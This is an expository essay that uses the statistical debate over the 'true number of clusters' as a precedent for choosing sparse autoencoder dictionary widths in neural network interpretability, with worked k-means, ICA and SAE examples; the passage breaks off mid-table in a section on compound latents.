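# The lack of a true number of clusters as a precedent for choosing the width of a sparse dictionary

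## Two problems of choosing a number

Cluster analysis is the part of statistics concerned with finding groups in a set of objects. Biologists use it to delimit species, physicians to classify diseases, and companies to divide customers into market segments. Many of its methods require the user to choose the number of groups, and statisticians have long disputed whether that number is a fact about the data or a choice of the analyst. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks now face what looks like a similar question. They break a network's internal states into a "dictionary" of learned units, whose size they must fix before they start, and nobody has shown that any size is the right one. The older dispute may serve as a precedent, depending on what went wrong with the search for a true number of clusters and whether the same thing goes wrong with dictionaries.

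### Clusters and k-means

A cluster analysis starts from objects and some record of how they differ. Hennig (2018) explains in *What are the true clusters?* that this record can be measured variables, dissimilarities between pairs of objects, or weighted links in a graph. In the simplest case, each object is a number or a list of numbers, and the distance between two objects is the ordinary geometric one. A partition puts each object in exactly one group, and K is the number of groups. Some methods allow groups to overlap or leave objects out, but the argument about the true number of clusters is easiest to follow for partitions.

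The best-known method is k-means. The user names K, and the method looks for K centres that make the following sum as small as possible:

W(K) = Σᵢ minₖ ‖xᵢ − cₖ‖²

Here xᵢ is the i-th object and cₖ the k-th centre, so W is the sum of the squared distances from each object to its nearest centre. The best centre for a group is the mean of its members, which is why the method is called k-means. The usual algorithm assigns each object to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its objects, and repeats until nothing changes. It can get stuck at a partition that is not the best, so users run it from several starting points. Squaring gives large distances more weight, so k-means tends to produce homogeneous groups of roughly equal size, whether or not any gap separates them, as Hennig (2015) points out in *Clustering strategy and method selection*.

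Eight numbers are enough to show the difficulty: 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24, 25. Someone who marks them on a line will probably see two groups, one near 0 and one near 25. On a second look each of the two falls apart into a pair of pairs, which makes four. The best k-means partitions come out like this:

| K | Best partition | W(K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all eight together | 834 |
| 2 | {0, 1, 4, 5}, {20, 21, 24, 25} | 34 |
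| 3 | {0, 1}, {4, 5}, {20, 21, 24, 25}, or its mirror image | 18 |
| 4 | {0, 1}, {4, 5}, {20, 21}, {24, 25} | 2 |
| 8 | each number alone | 0 |

W goes down with every added group and reaches zero when each number has its own group. Choosing K to minimize W would therefore give eight groups. One can argue for two groups because W falls from 834 to 34, or for four because it falls a further seventeenfold to 2, but either argument needs a rule that is not part of k-means.

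### Sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens, passing each through a series of layers. At each layer, the model's internal state for a token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. Interpretability researchers want to know what each part of this vector represents. The individual entries, called neurons, are poor candidates for such parts because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic script") than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activation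 vectors.

If that is right, each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list, and one can try to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for this purpose. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into m numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from those numbers. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*:

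f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The function σ keeps the m numbers from going negative and sets many of them to zero. Each number is the activation of one latent, a unit the SAE has learned. The latent's direction is the matching column of W_dec. A feature is something the studied network is supposed to represent. Many papers also call latents "features", but it is better to keep the two terms separate because how well latents match features is an open question.

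Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two main parts, averaged over a large sample of activation vectors:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first part is the squared difference between the vector and its rebuilt version, and its average is the reconstruction error. The second part is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. In the simplest design, the penalty is the sum of the latents' activations. Without it, a wide SAE could copy its input. Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on one input. As with K in k-means, somebody has to choose the dictionary width m before training begins.

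Researchers have chosen very different dictionary widths. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. At every width, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that were. Templeton and colleagues also looked for the best number of latents for a given computing budget, and found that it grew with the budget. Choosing the width this way is a sensible use of a training budget, but it doesn't estimate how many features the model has.

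*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that, in an idealised version of the problem without the restrictions of a real encoder, the loss cannot determine m by itself, much as the k-means loss cannot determine the number of clusters. Suppose two latents, with directions along the two axes of a plane, reconstruct the point (3, 4). Their activations are 3 and 4, so the penalty is 7. A single latent pointing straight at (3, 4) reconstructs it equally well with an activation of 5. If adding latents carries no penalty, replacing a combination with a dedicated latent always lowers the loss, and with no limit on width, some optimal solution has one latent per data point. Narrower dictionaries can sometimes reach the same minimum, because points on one ray from the SAE's bias vector can share a latent and points very close to the bias vector need none. The width at which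 the loss stops improving then depends on λ and on how the data points happen to be arranged, and need not be related to the number of features.

### Why researchers hoped for a right width

The hope of finding a true number of features came from the superposition hypothesis. If a network represents a finite list of features, the list has a definite length. A dictionary shorter than the list has to merge some features or leave them out, and a long enough one might contain them all. A 2023 forum post, *a small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, estimated "very, very tentatively" that a 64-neuron layer of a tiny language model held between 512 and 1,024 features.

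Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning with an unlimited dictionary would return some idealised set of features. A narrower dictionary would then cover about the same ground with less specific latents, and finding the correct number would matter less than one might think. They had some evidence that latents are more than accidents of one training run. When they trained the same small model twice from different random starting points and matched each latent of one dictionary to its closest counterpart in the other, the median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. But the matched dictionaries had the same width, so this result does not show whether another width would have been better. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks really are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

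Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no rival versions), complete (it contains every feature needed) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). Uniqueness has to allow for reordering because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the order of the latents is arbitrary. The same passage warns against treating an SAE as revealing "the" unique feature basis. Finding a canonical dictionary would settle the choice of width, because m would be the number of units in it.

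Atomicity is the hard condition to meet. The four pairs among the eight numbers look like natural atoms, but 0 and 1 could still be separated. Ruling that out requires a criterion for legitimate splits, which the definition of "canonical" does not supply. Leask and colleagues experimented with dictionaries of different widths and examined feature splitting, in which widening the dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. They concluded that larger SAEs are unlikely to deliver a canonical set, and they called the choice of width subjective. They remained unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

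That uncertainty is easy to overlook because two different numbers are involved. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish the number of features, which is unknown, from the dictionary width, which the researcher picks. Training SAEs at different widths does not measure the number of features. So there may be no right width even if the network has a definite number of features.

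### Four meanings of "no true number"

Statisticians are used to hearing that the number of clusters is not a fact. According to *On the Persistence of Clustering Solutions and True Number of Clusters* (2018), there is no single agreed notion of natural clusters or of their true number. Hennig's handbook chapter is blunter: "there is no unique 'true' number of clusters". Statements like these can mean at least four things:

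1. No number is defined until somebody says what a cluster is.
2. A number exists, but the data cannot reveal it.
3. Several levels of grouping are equally real, and each has its own number.
4. The data vary continuously, and any division is a convenience.

A missing definition is the easiest of these problems to fix. *Recovering the number of clusters in data sets with noise features* (2016) first defines a cluster as a homogeneous group of entities. This is too loose to determine a number, so the paper narrows it to clusters that suit k-means, which are compact, roughly spherical and similar in spread. Once there is a rule for what belongs together, the number of clusters follows. For the eight numbers, grouping neighbours that differ by no more than 2 gives four groups, while allowing differences of up to 10 gives two. Dictionaries lack a corresponding criterion for when a property of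 the input counts as one feature and when it counts as three.

A different problem arises when a true number exists but can't be found. If a machine with a dial had printed the eight numbers, the dial may have had four positions and little noise, or two positions and more noise. The dial has a definite number of positions, but eight readings may be too few to establish it. For SAEs, Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues, who drew data from two round Gaussian clouds of equal weight in 100 dimensions, so that the number of generating features was two by construction. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents still had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two, at every penalty weight tried up to about 7. The comparison assumes unlimited data, so a larger sample would not have helped. The SAE loss failed as a way of counting, but the data still seem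 to have been enough to determine the number. A statistician who knew that they came from a mixture of Gaussian clouds could have fitted that model and found two.

Even knowing the true number of clusters would not always settle which partition to use. *Recovering the number of clusters in data sets with noise features* describes a case with two true clusters in which a method puts the border in the wrong place when it is set to find two. When set to find three, the method recovers one cluster exactly and cuts the other in half, which is better for many purposes.

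Where several levels are real, neither a sharper definition nor more data will reduce them to one. Biological classification has families, genera, species and subspecies, and Hennig notes that clusters in the data may appear at more than one of these levels. The eight numbers also have more than one level. If we define a cluster as a group in which every gap is smaller than the gap to the nearest outsider, the only clusters besides single numbers and the whole set are the four pairs and the two groups of four. The partition into pairs just subdivides the two groups of four, so we don't have to choose between the two partitions. If features are like this, a coarse dictionary and a fine one could both be correct.

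In the continuous case, the gaps are filled and the data are all the whole numbers from 0 to 25. K-means with K = 2 now returns 0 to 12 and 13 to 25, and with K = 4 it returns four runs of six or seven numbers, but these groups don't reflect any real divisions in the data. In Hennig's version, points are spread evenly over a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. K-means with two centres reliably cuts the rectangle across the middle, with only a few doubtful points along the border, so a stable result doesn't prove that groups exist. Something similar may happen inside networks. Shi and colleagues mention a language model in which the running count of characters lies along a curve. An SAE built from single directions has to cover such a curve piece by piece, and a finer approximation can take more pieces, so it would be a mistake to look for a true number of them.

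Each reading calls for a different remedy. If a definition is missing, researchers should write one down, and if the number is hidden, they should look for better evidence. If there are several real levels, it would make sense to report more than one width, and if the variation is continuous, the choice of width depends on the purpose of the analysis. Different readings may hold for different features in the same network. The statistical results also do not all support the same reading, and later sections show which one each result supports.

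### What a precedent can show

A precedent can show that a question of the same form had no answer in a similar case. This is a reason to doubt that the question has an answer in the new case, and to be suspicious of any criterion that appears to supply one. It is much weaker than a proof about dictionaries, which requires mathematical analysis of the SAE loss itself, like Dorrell's, or experiments on trained dictionaries, like those of Leask and colleagues.

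The strength of the precedent depends on why the search for a true K failed and whether the same reason applies to an SAE. The two cases differ in at least two ways. A partition puts each object in exactly one group, while an SAE describes a single token with up to a few hundred latents at once and adds up their directions. Researchers can also intervene on a neural network, whereas the analyst of the eight numbers has only those numbers. When Bricken and colleagues set the activation of a latent for Arabic script to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. Analysts can't run this kind of experiment on a table of distances, so a clustering result that depends on having only points and distances may apply only partly to SAEs.

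## How k-means turns into a sparse dictionary

Two changes to k-means produce a sparse dictionary, so the comparison between K and m is more than an analogy. Making the changes one at a time shows which parts of the clustering problem remain in an SAE.

### From one centre to several directions

Engineers use k-means to compress data, a method called vector quantisation. They keep a short list of representative vectors and replace each data vector with the index of the closest entry on the list. With K = 2, the list for the eight numbers is 2.5 and 22.5, so 0, 1, 4 and 5 are reconstructed as 2.5 and the other four as 22.5. The total squared error of the reconstruction is W(2).

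The same reconstruction fits the formula for an SAE's decoder. Let the K centres be the columns of W_dec, leave out the bias, and write

x̂ = W_dec z

where z is a list of K numbers with a 1 in the place of the nearest centre and 0 everywhere else. K-means is therefore a dictionary of width K in which one latent is active on each object, always with an activation of 1. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, treat it as an extreme case of sparse coding, the general task of rebuilding vectors from a few entries of a dictionary.

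Suppose now that the one active latent may have any positive activation. A single latent with direction 1 then rebuilds each of the eight numbers exactly, with the number itself as the activation, so the question of how many groups there are disappears. The effect is less drastic in a plane. Take the points (2, 1), (1, 2), (20, 10) and (10, 20). K-means with K = 2 groups the two points near the origin together and the two distant points together, with W = 101. Two latents pointing along (2, 1) and (1, 2) rebuild all four points exactly, and each is active on one near point and one distant point. Objects that share a latent now share a direction, but they can be far apart.

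The other change is to let several latents be active at once and add up their contributions. A fifth point at (3, 3) needs a third latent as long as only one may be active. If two may be active, the existing pair is enough, since (3, 3) is the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 2). In general, one looks for the dictionary and the activations that minimise

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − W_dec zᵢ‖², with at most s nonzero entries in each zᵢ

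Setting s = 1 and making every nonzero entry equal to 1 gives back k-means.

### K-SVD

Aharon and colleagues designed the K-SVD algorithm for this problem and presented it as a direct generalisation of k-means. Like k-means, it alternates between two steps. The first step keeps the dictionary fixed, picks at most s directions for each data vector and sets their coefficients. Finding the best choice is intractable in general, so in their experiments they used a greedy search that added one direction at a time. The second step improves the directions one by one. For each direction, the algorithm takes the data vectors that use it, subtracts what the other directions contribute to them, and fits a new direction and new coefficients to the remainder using the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix technique.

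If each vector uses only one direction, there is nothing to subtract. If its coefficient must also be 1, the best-fitting direction is the mean of the vectors that use it, and the algorithm is k-means.

K-SVD still takes the number of directions as an input. To test it, Aharon and colleagues generated 1,500 vectors in 20 dimensions, each a random combination of three directions from a random dictionary of 50. They then counted how many of the 50 directions the algorithm recovered, with and without added noise. They had set both the dictionary size and the number of directions per vector to the correct values, so the test measured how well K-SVD finds the directions when their number is known.

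Nobody knew the number of directions for 8-by-8-pixel patches from photographs of faces, and Aharon and colleagues chose 441 to compare the result with a ready-made dictionary of that size. During training, K-SVD can also replace rarely used directions and near-duplicates with data vectors that the dictionary represents badly. This improves the dictionary but keeps the width the user set. Aharon and colleagues mentioned letting the number of directions grow during training, but had not tried it.

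### The regions of an SAE

An SAE's encoder computes all m activations in one pass instead of searching for the best combination of directions. The TopK SAE, a common design, keeps the s largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, worked out how a TopK SAE divides the space of activation vectors.

With s = 1, an encoder can divide the inputs exactly as k-means does. The squared distance from x to a centre c is ‖x‖² − 2c·x + ‖c‖². The first term is the same for every centre, so the nearest centre has the largest c·x − ‖c‖²/2. An encoder can compute this with c as a row of W_enc and −‖c‖²/2 as the bias. For the centres 2.5 and 22.5, the two latents compute 2.5x − 3.125 and 22.5x − 253.125. These are equal at x = 12.5, halfway between the centres. Other biases would move the border away from the midpoint, where k-means always puts it.

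With a larger s, each combination of active latents has its own region. As long as the combination stays the same, the SAE multiplies x by one fixed matrix and adds one fixed vector, so it is an affine function on that region. The number of possible regions is the number of ways to choose s latents out of m:

C(m, s) = m! / (s! (m − s)!)

Four latents with two active give at most six regions, one for each of the pairs 12, 13, 14, 23, 24 and 34. The same four latents give at most four regions if one is active, and at most 2⁴ = 16 if any number can be active. There may be fewer regions, because some combinations may never occur. Four encoder rows and four biases determine all six regions, so one cannot place them as freely as six k-means centres.

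Budd and colleagues describe an SAE as a generalisation of a "k-means autoencoder", which outputs a single point, the centre, for each region. An SAE's output can vary within a region. They compare the SAE with the most accurate function that is affine on each region. That function gives each region its own centre and adds corrections along the directions in which the region's points vary most, a method known as local principal component analysis (PCA). An SAE is less accurate because it has to use the same m directions everywhere. But the shared directions are also the reason to interpret latents, since in the more accurate function the third entry of the code in one region is unrelated to the third entry in another.

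They illustrated this with 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters: a horizontal streak, a square and a diagonal streak. They trained SAEs with 80 latents and allowed either one or three to be active. The SAEs had a lower reconstruction error than k-means with three centres, but a higher one than three centres with one PCA direction each.

The comparison is uneven, though, because k-means with 80 centres would have had almost no error on 100 points. The theorem also does not explain why the SAE with three active latents did worse than local PCA, since three latents that are always active could in principle rebuild every point in a plane exactly. The experiment is more useful for showing how quickly the number of regions grows. With 80 latents and three active at a time, there are 82,160 possible combinations for 100 points.

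### Where K and m come apart

In the special case of k-means, m and K are the same number. In an ordinary SAE they differ in several ways:

| | K in k-means | m in an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Units that describe one object | exactly one | often many |
| Activation of a unit | always 1 | any positive number |
| Reconstruction | one centre | a sum of directions |
| Number of regions | K | up to C(m, s), or 2ᵐ if s is not fixed |
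| Other settings that control granularity | none | L0, through s or the penalty weight λ |
| Width needed for zero error | the number of distinct objects | depends on L0 |

The most important difference for the precedent is that a dictionary can add several latents together to represent one input. If an input can have or lack each of ten independent properties, a partition needs 1,024 groups to separate every combination, while a dictionary can manage with ten latents. Someone who clustered such data might find no convincing number of groups, even though there were exactly ten properties. Failures to find a true K are therefore weaker evidence against a true number of features than they seem.

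Latents also differ from clusters in how they group objects. Comparing the groups in two partitions shows whether or not one refines the other, but for dictionaries refinement is a matter of degree. Two narrow latents can be active on the same token, can both miss tokens on which a broad latent was active, and can be active on tokens where it was not. Before counting splits, researchers have to decide how much overlap they require.

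Finally, a sparse dictionary has a second setting, L0, which has no counterpart in k-means, and the width that a dataset needs depends on it. The five points in the plane need three latents for a perfect reconstruction if only one may be active, and two latents if two may be active. At one extreme is Dorrell's case, in which each data point has its own latent. At the other, with no limit on L0, a dictionary that copies the neurons rebuilds every vector exactly (with two latents per neuron if the entries can be negative). The question of the right m is therefore incomplete until someone has chosen L0, and a theorem about K alone can't settle that choice.

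### Counting components in brain scans

One might hope that addition makes the counting problem go away, since a dictionary doesn't need a separate unit for each combination. Brain imaging gives some reason for doubt. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal related to brain activity in many small volumes called voxels. To find networks of regions that work together, researchers often use independent component analysis (ICA), which models the recording X as a sum:

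X = Σₖ aₖ sₖᵀ

Here sₖ is a map of the brain, with a weight for each voxel, and aₖ is the strength of that map over time. ICA looks for maps that are as statistically independent as possible. The maps can overlap, and their contributions add up, much as the latents of an SAE do. The user has to choose the number of maps in advance.

Brain researchers have not agreed on how to choose the number of components. *Multilevel Mapping of Sexual Dimorphism in Intrinsic Functional Brain Networks* (2019) calls the number an analytic choice and reports results for 15, 40 and 100 components. In *Snowball ICA* (2020), four published criteria gave 16, 648, 806 and 830 components for the same dataset. *Robust Data Driven Model Order Estimation for Independent Component Analysis of fMRI* (2014) found that a criterion based on stability under resampling clearly outperformed several common ones over a wide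 range of signal strengths, but it still describes the field as lacking a consensus.

Wylie, Kronberg and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome*, examined how the maps change as their number grows. They ran ICA on scans of 1,084 healthy adults at rest, with each number of components from 2 to 10, then in steps of 10 up to 300. At the lower numbers, they compared the maps with templates of known brain networks.

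With two components, one map combined visual and attention regions, while the other mainly covered frontal and parietal regions involved in cognitive control. At five components, the visual network split into a central and a peripheral part. At ten, the somatomotor network, which deals with touch and movement, split into a part for the face and a part for the body. The best-matching map's correlation with the template for the whole somatomotor network fell from 0.66 at nine components to 0.37 at ten.

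However, the maps did not form a strict tree. With two or three components, no map resembled the somatomotor network (correlations of 0.12 and −0.09), but with four, one did (0.56). When the control network split at eight components, only its right half appeared; the left half was missing until nine. The central visual map existed for several steps alongside a broader visual map that it partly overlapped. A partition can't contain both a group and a part of that group.

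Wylie and colleagues explain the splitting by a shortage of components. If the data contain more independent sources than the user has asked for, ICA has to leave some out or combine several into one map. They supported this with a further test, in which they ran ICA with two components, subtracted the most stable one from the data, and repeated the procedure. The somatomotor network appeared after three rounds, so it had been in the data all along.

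On this account there could still be a true number of sources, at which the bundling would stop, but Wylie and colleagues did not identify one. They treated the number of components as a setting they could adjust to study the brain at several scales. ICA on fMRI data usually starts by compressing the data to fewer dimensions, and the number of dimensions also affected their results. When they kept two components but raised the number of dimensions from 2 to 30, they got entirely different maps, which no longer centred on the brain's gray matter.

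These ICA results show that choosing a number can still be difficult when units overlap and add up, so the exclusive groups of k-means cannot be the only cause of the difficulty. The results can't show that a dictionary has no right width, though. Unlike an SAE, ICA does not limit how many components are active at once, and the brain may really be organised at several levels, which a language model need not be.

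Larger samples have not ended the splitting. In *Ultrafine brain intrinsic connectivity networks template via very-high-order independent component analysis*, Mirzaeian, Jensen and colleagues (2025) started with scans of 100,517 people and ran ICA with 500 components on the 57,709 that passed quality checks. Of those components, 131 were reliable, reappeared when the researchers split the sample in half, and lay mainly in gray matter. One sensorimotor network from an earlier, coarser set of maps matched two of the new networks, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.55, and a network in the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, also matched two, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.59.

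The finer maps were thus reproducible, but the coarser set had also passed tests of reliability, so reproducibility alone does not favour either. The figure of 131 depends on the 500 components that the researchers requested and on a similarity threshold of 0.80, so it is not a count of the brain's networks. Mirzaeian and colleagues suggest trying still more components, and combining the fine maps with the coarse ones instead of replacing them. *ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks* (2013) had similarly recommended analysing several numbers of components together, although it found that 20 and 70 gave the most informative networks.

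## What happens when a dictionary is widened

Latents split much as the brain maps do when researchers ask for more of them. Bricken and colleagues, who named this effect feature splitting, widened the dictionaries for their small language model while keeping the penalty weight fixed. At width 512, one latent was active throughout strings of base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. At 4,096, three latents divided these strings between them, and at 16,384 there were many more.

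### One latent becomes three

Two of the three base64 latents were easy to label, since one responded more to letters and the other to digits. The third was hard to interpret until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. It turned out to be active on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The researchers had not been looking for this distinction, so they probably did not read it into the data.

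The splits also matched differences in what the model predicted. After a single digit in a base64 string, another digit is unlikely, because the tokenizer would have joined the two into one token. So the digit latent favoured digits much less than the letter latent did. Latents for "the" split by subject. In the narrowest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of "denominator" and "theorem". At a width of 16,384, a latent for "the" in machine-learning text favoured "dataset" and "classifier". One of the wider dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the".

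To explain why latents split as a dictionary is widened, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of true features. They supposed that these features form tight clusters, because features with similar effects on the model's output need similar directions. A narrow dictionary would have room for only one latent per cluster, and splitting should stop once every feature has its own latent.

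They also said the picture could fail if a feature were a continuous family of directions that no finite list of single directions describes uniquely. In that case, they wrote, finding the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed problem. They suggested that such families might be why splitting continued as they widened their dictionaries.

Some of the same researchers had already looked for a natural stopping point in an easier case. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes their dictionaries for very small networks, with 16 to 64 neurons per layer, that classify handwritten digits. They hoped to find an "elbow", a number of latents beyond which the reconstruction error would fall much more slowly, but found none. A low error required either about as many latents as images or many active latents per image. The latents looked like templates for different ways of drawing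 a digit, and the researchers could not tell whether these were features of the network or just clusters of similar images.

### Eight widths on one layer

In the most systematic comparison, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, doubling the width each time. Each SAE was trained on 300 million tokens with the same penalty weight. The last column of the table shows how much of the model's ability to predict text remained when the reconstruction replaced the real activation vector. Zero means the reconstruction did no better than the average activation vector.

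| Width m | L0 | Reconstruction error (MSE) | Change from previous width | Prediction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | −18% | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | −15% | 93.7% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | −14% | 94.9% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | −10% | 95.8% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | −9% | 96.3% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | −9% | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | −6% | 97.0% |

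The error falls with every doubling of the dictionary's width, and there is no elbow here either. The number of latents active per token (L0) barely changes from a width of 3,072 upwards, so the later reductions in error do not come from using more latents per token.

The gains do shrink, perhaps because the widest dictionaries were running out of features to find, or because they were trained too little. A wider dictionary needs more training, and these all got the same amount. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of tokens an SAE on GPT-2 Small needs before it stops improving grows roughly as m^0.6. The widest dictionary in the table is 128 times as wide as the narrowest, so by this rule it would need about 18 times as many tokens. The rule is only a rough guide here, because Gao and colleagues used TopK SAEs and Leask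 and colleagues did not.

The gain from widening a dictionary can depend on the amount of training data. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs with about 32 active latents on the language model Llama-3.1 8B. Going from 16 thousand to 128 thousand latents raised the share of variance explained by 3.4 percentage points with 128 million training tokens, and by 6.7 points with 1.28 billion. Wider dictionaries also needed more distinct tokens, between 160 and 320 million at the largest width compared with 20 to 40 million at the smallest. When the sample was too small, repeating its tokens did not make up for the shortage, because repetition can't supply a feature that never occurs in the sample.

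Much wider dictionaries continue the trend. Templeton and colleagues found that, with the best division of computing power between width and training steps, the loss fell approximately as a power law in the computing power used. Gao and colleagues went up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the error in terms of width and L0. If one sets L0 to 32 in their formula, it comes to about

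error ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 m^(−0.163)

where an error of 1 is what one gets by always guessing the average activation vector. Each doubling of m removes about 11% of the second term, whatever the width. The first term looks like a floor that no width can get below, and Gao and colleagues suggested that it might reflect unstructured noise in the activations. But they also pointed out that an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild everything perfectly with a single active latent, simply by having a latent for every direction. The formula must therefore break down somewhere, and nothing in it marks a width as the right one.

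Gao and colleagues warned against using error to compare dictionaries of different widths. A wider dictionary gets a lower error more easily because it has more ways to describe each vector, so a lower error alone doesn't show that its latents are better units.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

The latents that a wider dictionary adds could be finer versions of existing ones or cover something the narrower dictionary missed. Leask and colleagues distinguished these cases by moving latents from one SAE to another, a method they call stitching. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum over latents, so they could add a term from another SAE and check whether the sum got closer to the real activation vector.

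For each latent in the wider dictionary, they first found the latent in the narrower one whose direction had the highest cosine similarity to its own. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the similarity was above 0.7, they called the wider dictionary's latent a reconstruction latent, and otherwise a novel latent.

In a forum post that preceded the paper, Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, report what happened when they added each of the 1,536 latents of the second-narrowest dictionary to the narrowest one, one at a time:

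| | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel latents (similarity up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction latents (above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterpart in the narrower dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.35, responds to words like "suggest" and "note". Where the "make sure" latent was active, the narrower dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the wider dictionary's was 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 novel latents at once cut the narrower dictionary's error by almost 10%.

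Adding reconstruction latents mostly made the reconstruction worse, because the narrower dictionary already covered what they represent and the sum then counted it twice. Leask and colleagues therefore swapped them for the similar latents in the narrower dictionary. These swaps almost always lowered L0. Most single swaps raised the error, but Leask and colleagues also report that swapping lowered it on average, which is possible if a few swaps helped a lot. They could turn one dictionary into the next in small steps by adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest.

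The distinction between novel and reconstruction latents is less sharp than the names suggest. Almost a third of the reconstruction latents lowered the error when added, so they too carried something new. Bussmann and Leask called their threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 instead for two SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B. The share of novel latents therefore doesn't measure how much a dictionary is missing. But it isn't just noise from training, because when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart above 0.7, compared with 57% of the latents in the table above.

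The novel latents are evidence against one part of Bricken and colleagues' conjecture. If a narrow dictionary covered everything a wide one does in less detail, it would have some broad latent that includes "make sure", and it doesn't seem to. But stitching doesn't test the main part of the conjecture, because showing that a narrow dictionary is incomplete doesn't show whether a wide enough one would be complete.

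### Taking latents apart

Stitching also revealed latents in the wider dictionary that were each similar to several latents in the narrower one. This suggested that some latents in wide dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second, much narrower SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of one of their wide dictionaries. It had 2,304 units (meta-latents) and rebuilt each direction from about four of them.

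The latent for Albert Einstein was split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. A latent for rugby was split into sports, references to Ireland and words starting with R, and one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Leask and colleagues checked such labels by giving a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to pick the matching latent out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Since the four wrong options were random latents, "sports" alone might be enough to identify rugby. The test therefore shows that the meta-latents are related to the latent, but not that they add up to it.

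The meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the directions. Some of the remainder could be further components that a better meta-SAE would find. Some of it could be specific to Einstein and not reducible to anything simpler, which would make the Einstein latent only partly a compound.

Even the part that does decompose can be explained in two ways. In the discussion under their post, Bussmann and Leask mention a latent for weekdays in the 768-wide dictionary. The 49,152-wide dictionary has latents for individual days, and the mean of their directions is close to the direction of the weekday latent. A meta-SAE could rebuild the Monday direction from a weekday part and a remainder, which makes Monday look like a compound. Equally, the days could be the real features and the weekday latent their average, like a k-means centre. We can't tell from the directions alone which description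 is right.

Leask and colleagues argue for the first description. Their meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, and replacing the meta-latents' directions with those of the most similar ordinary latents reduced the meta-SAE's accuracy only slightly. So the pieces are the same units that a narrower dictionary learns from the network itself. But averages of clusters would show the same resemblance, because a narrow dictionary may well learn averages.

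*MetaSAEs* (2026) turns the experiment into a training method. It trains a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalizes the main SAE for any direction that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild. This discourages compound latents without changing the width. If the resulting latents are hard to decompose, the penalty is at least part of the reason, so the difficulty is only weak evidence about what the network itself uses.

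### Six latents or nine

Why would an SAE learn compounds in the first place? Leask and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty, and illustrate this with coloured shapes. Each object is red, green or blue, and is a circle, a square or a triangle. Suppose the network has six features, one for each colour and shape, with perpendicular directions of length 1. The activation vector for a blue square is then the blue direction plus the square direction. Two dictionaries can rebuild all nine kinds of object:

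| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| What they stand for | one colour or one shape each | one combination each |
| Active on a blue square (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Activations | 1 and 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Sparsity penalty (sum of activations) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

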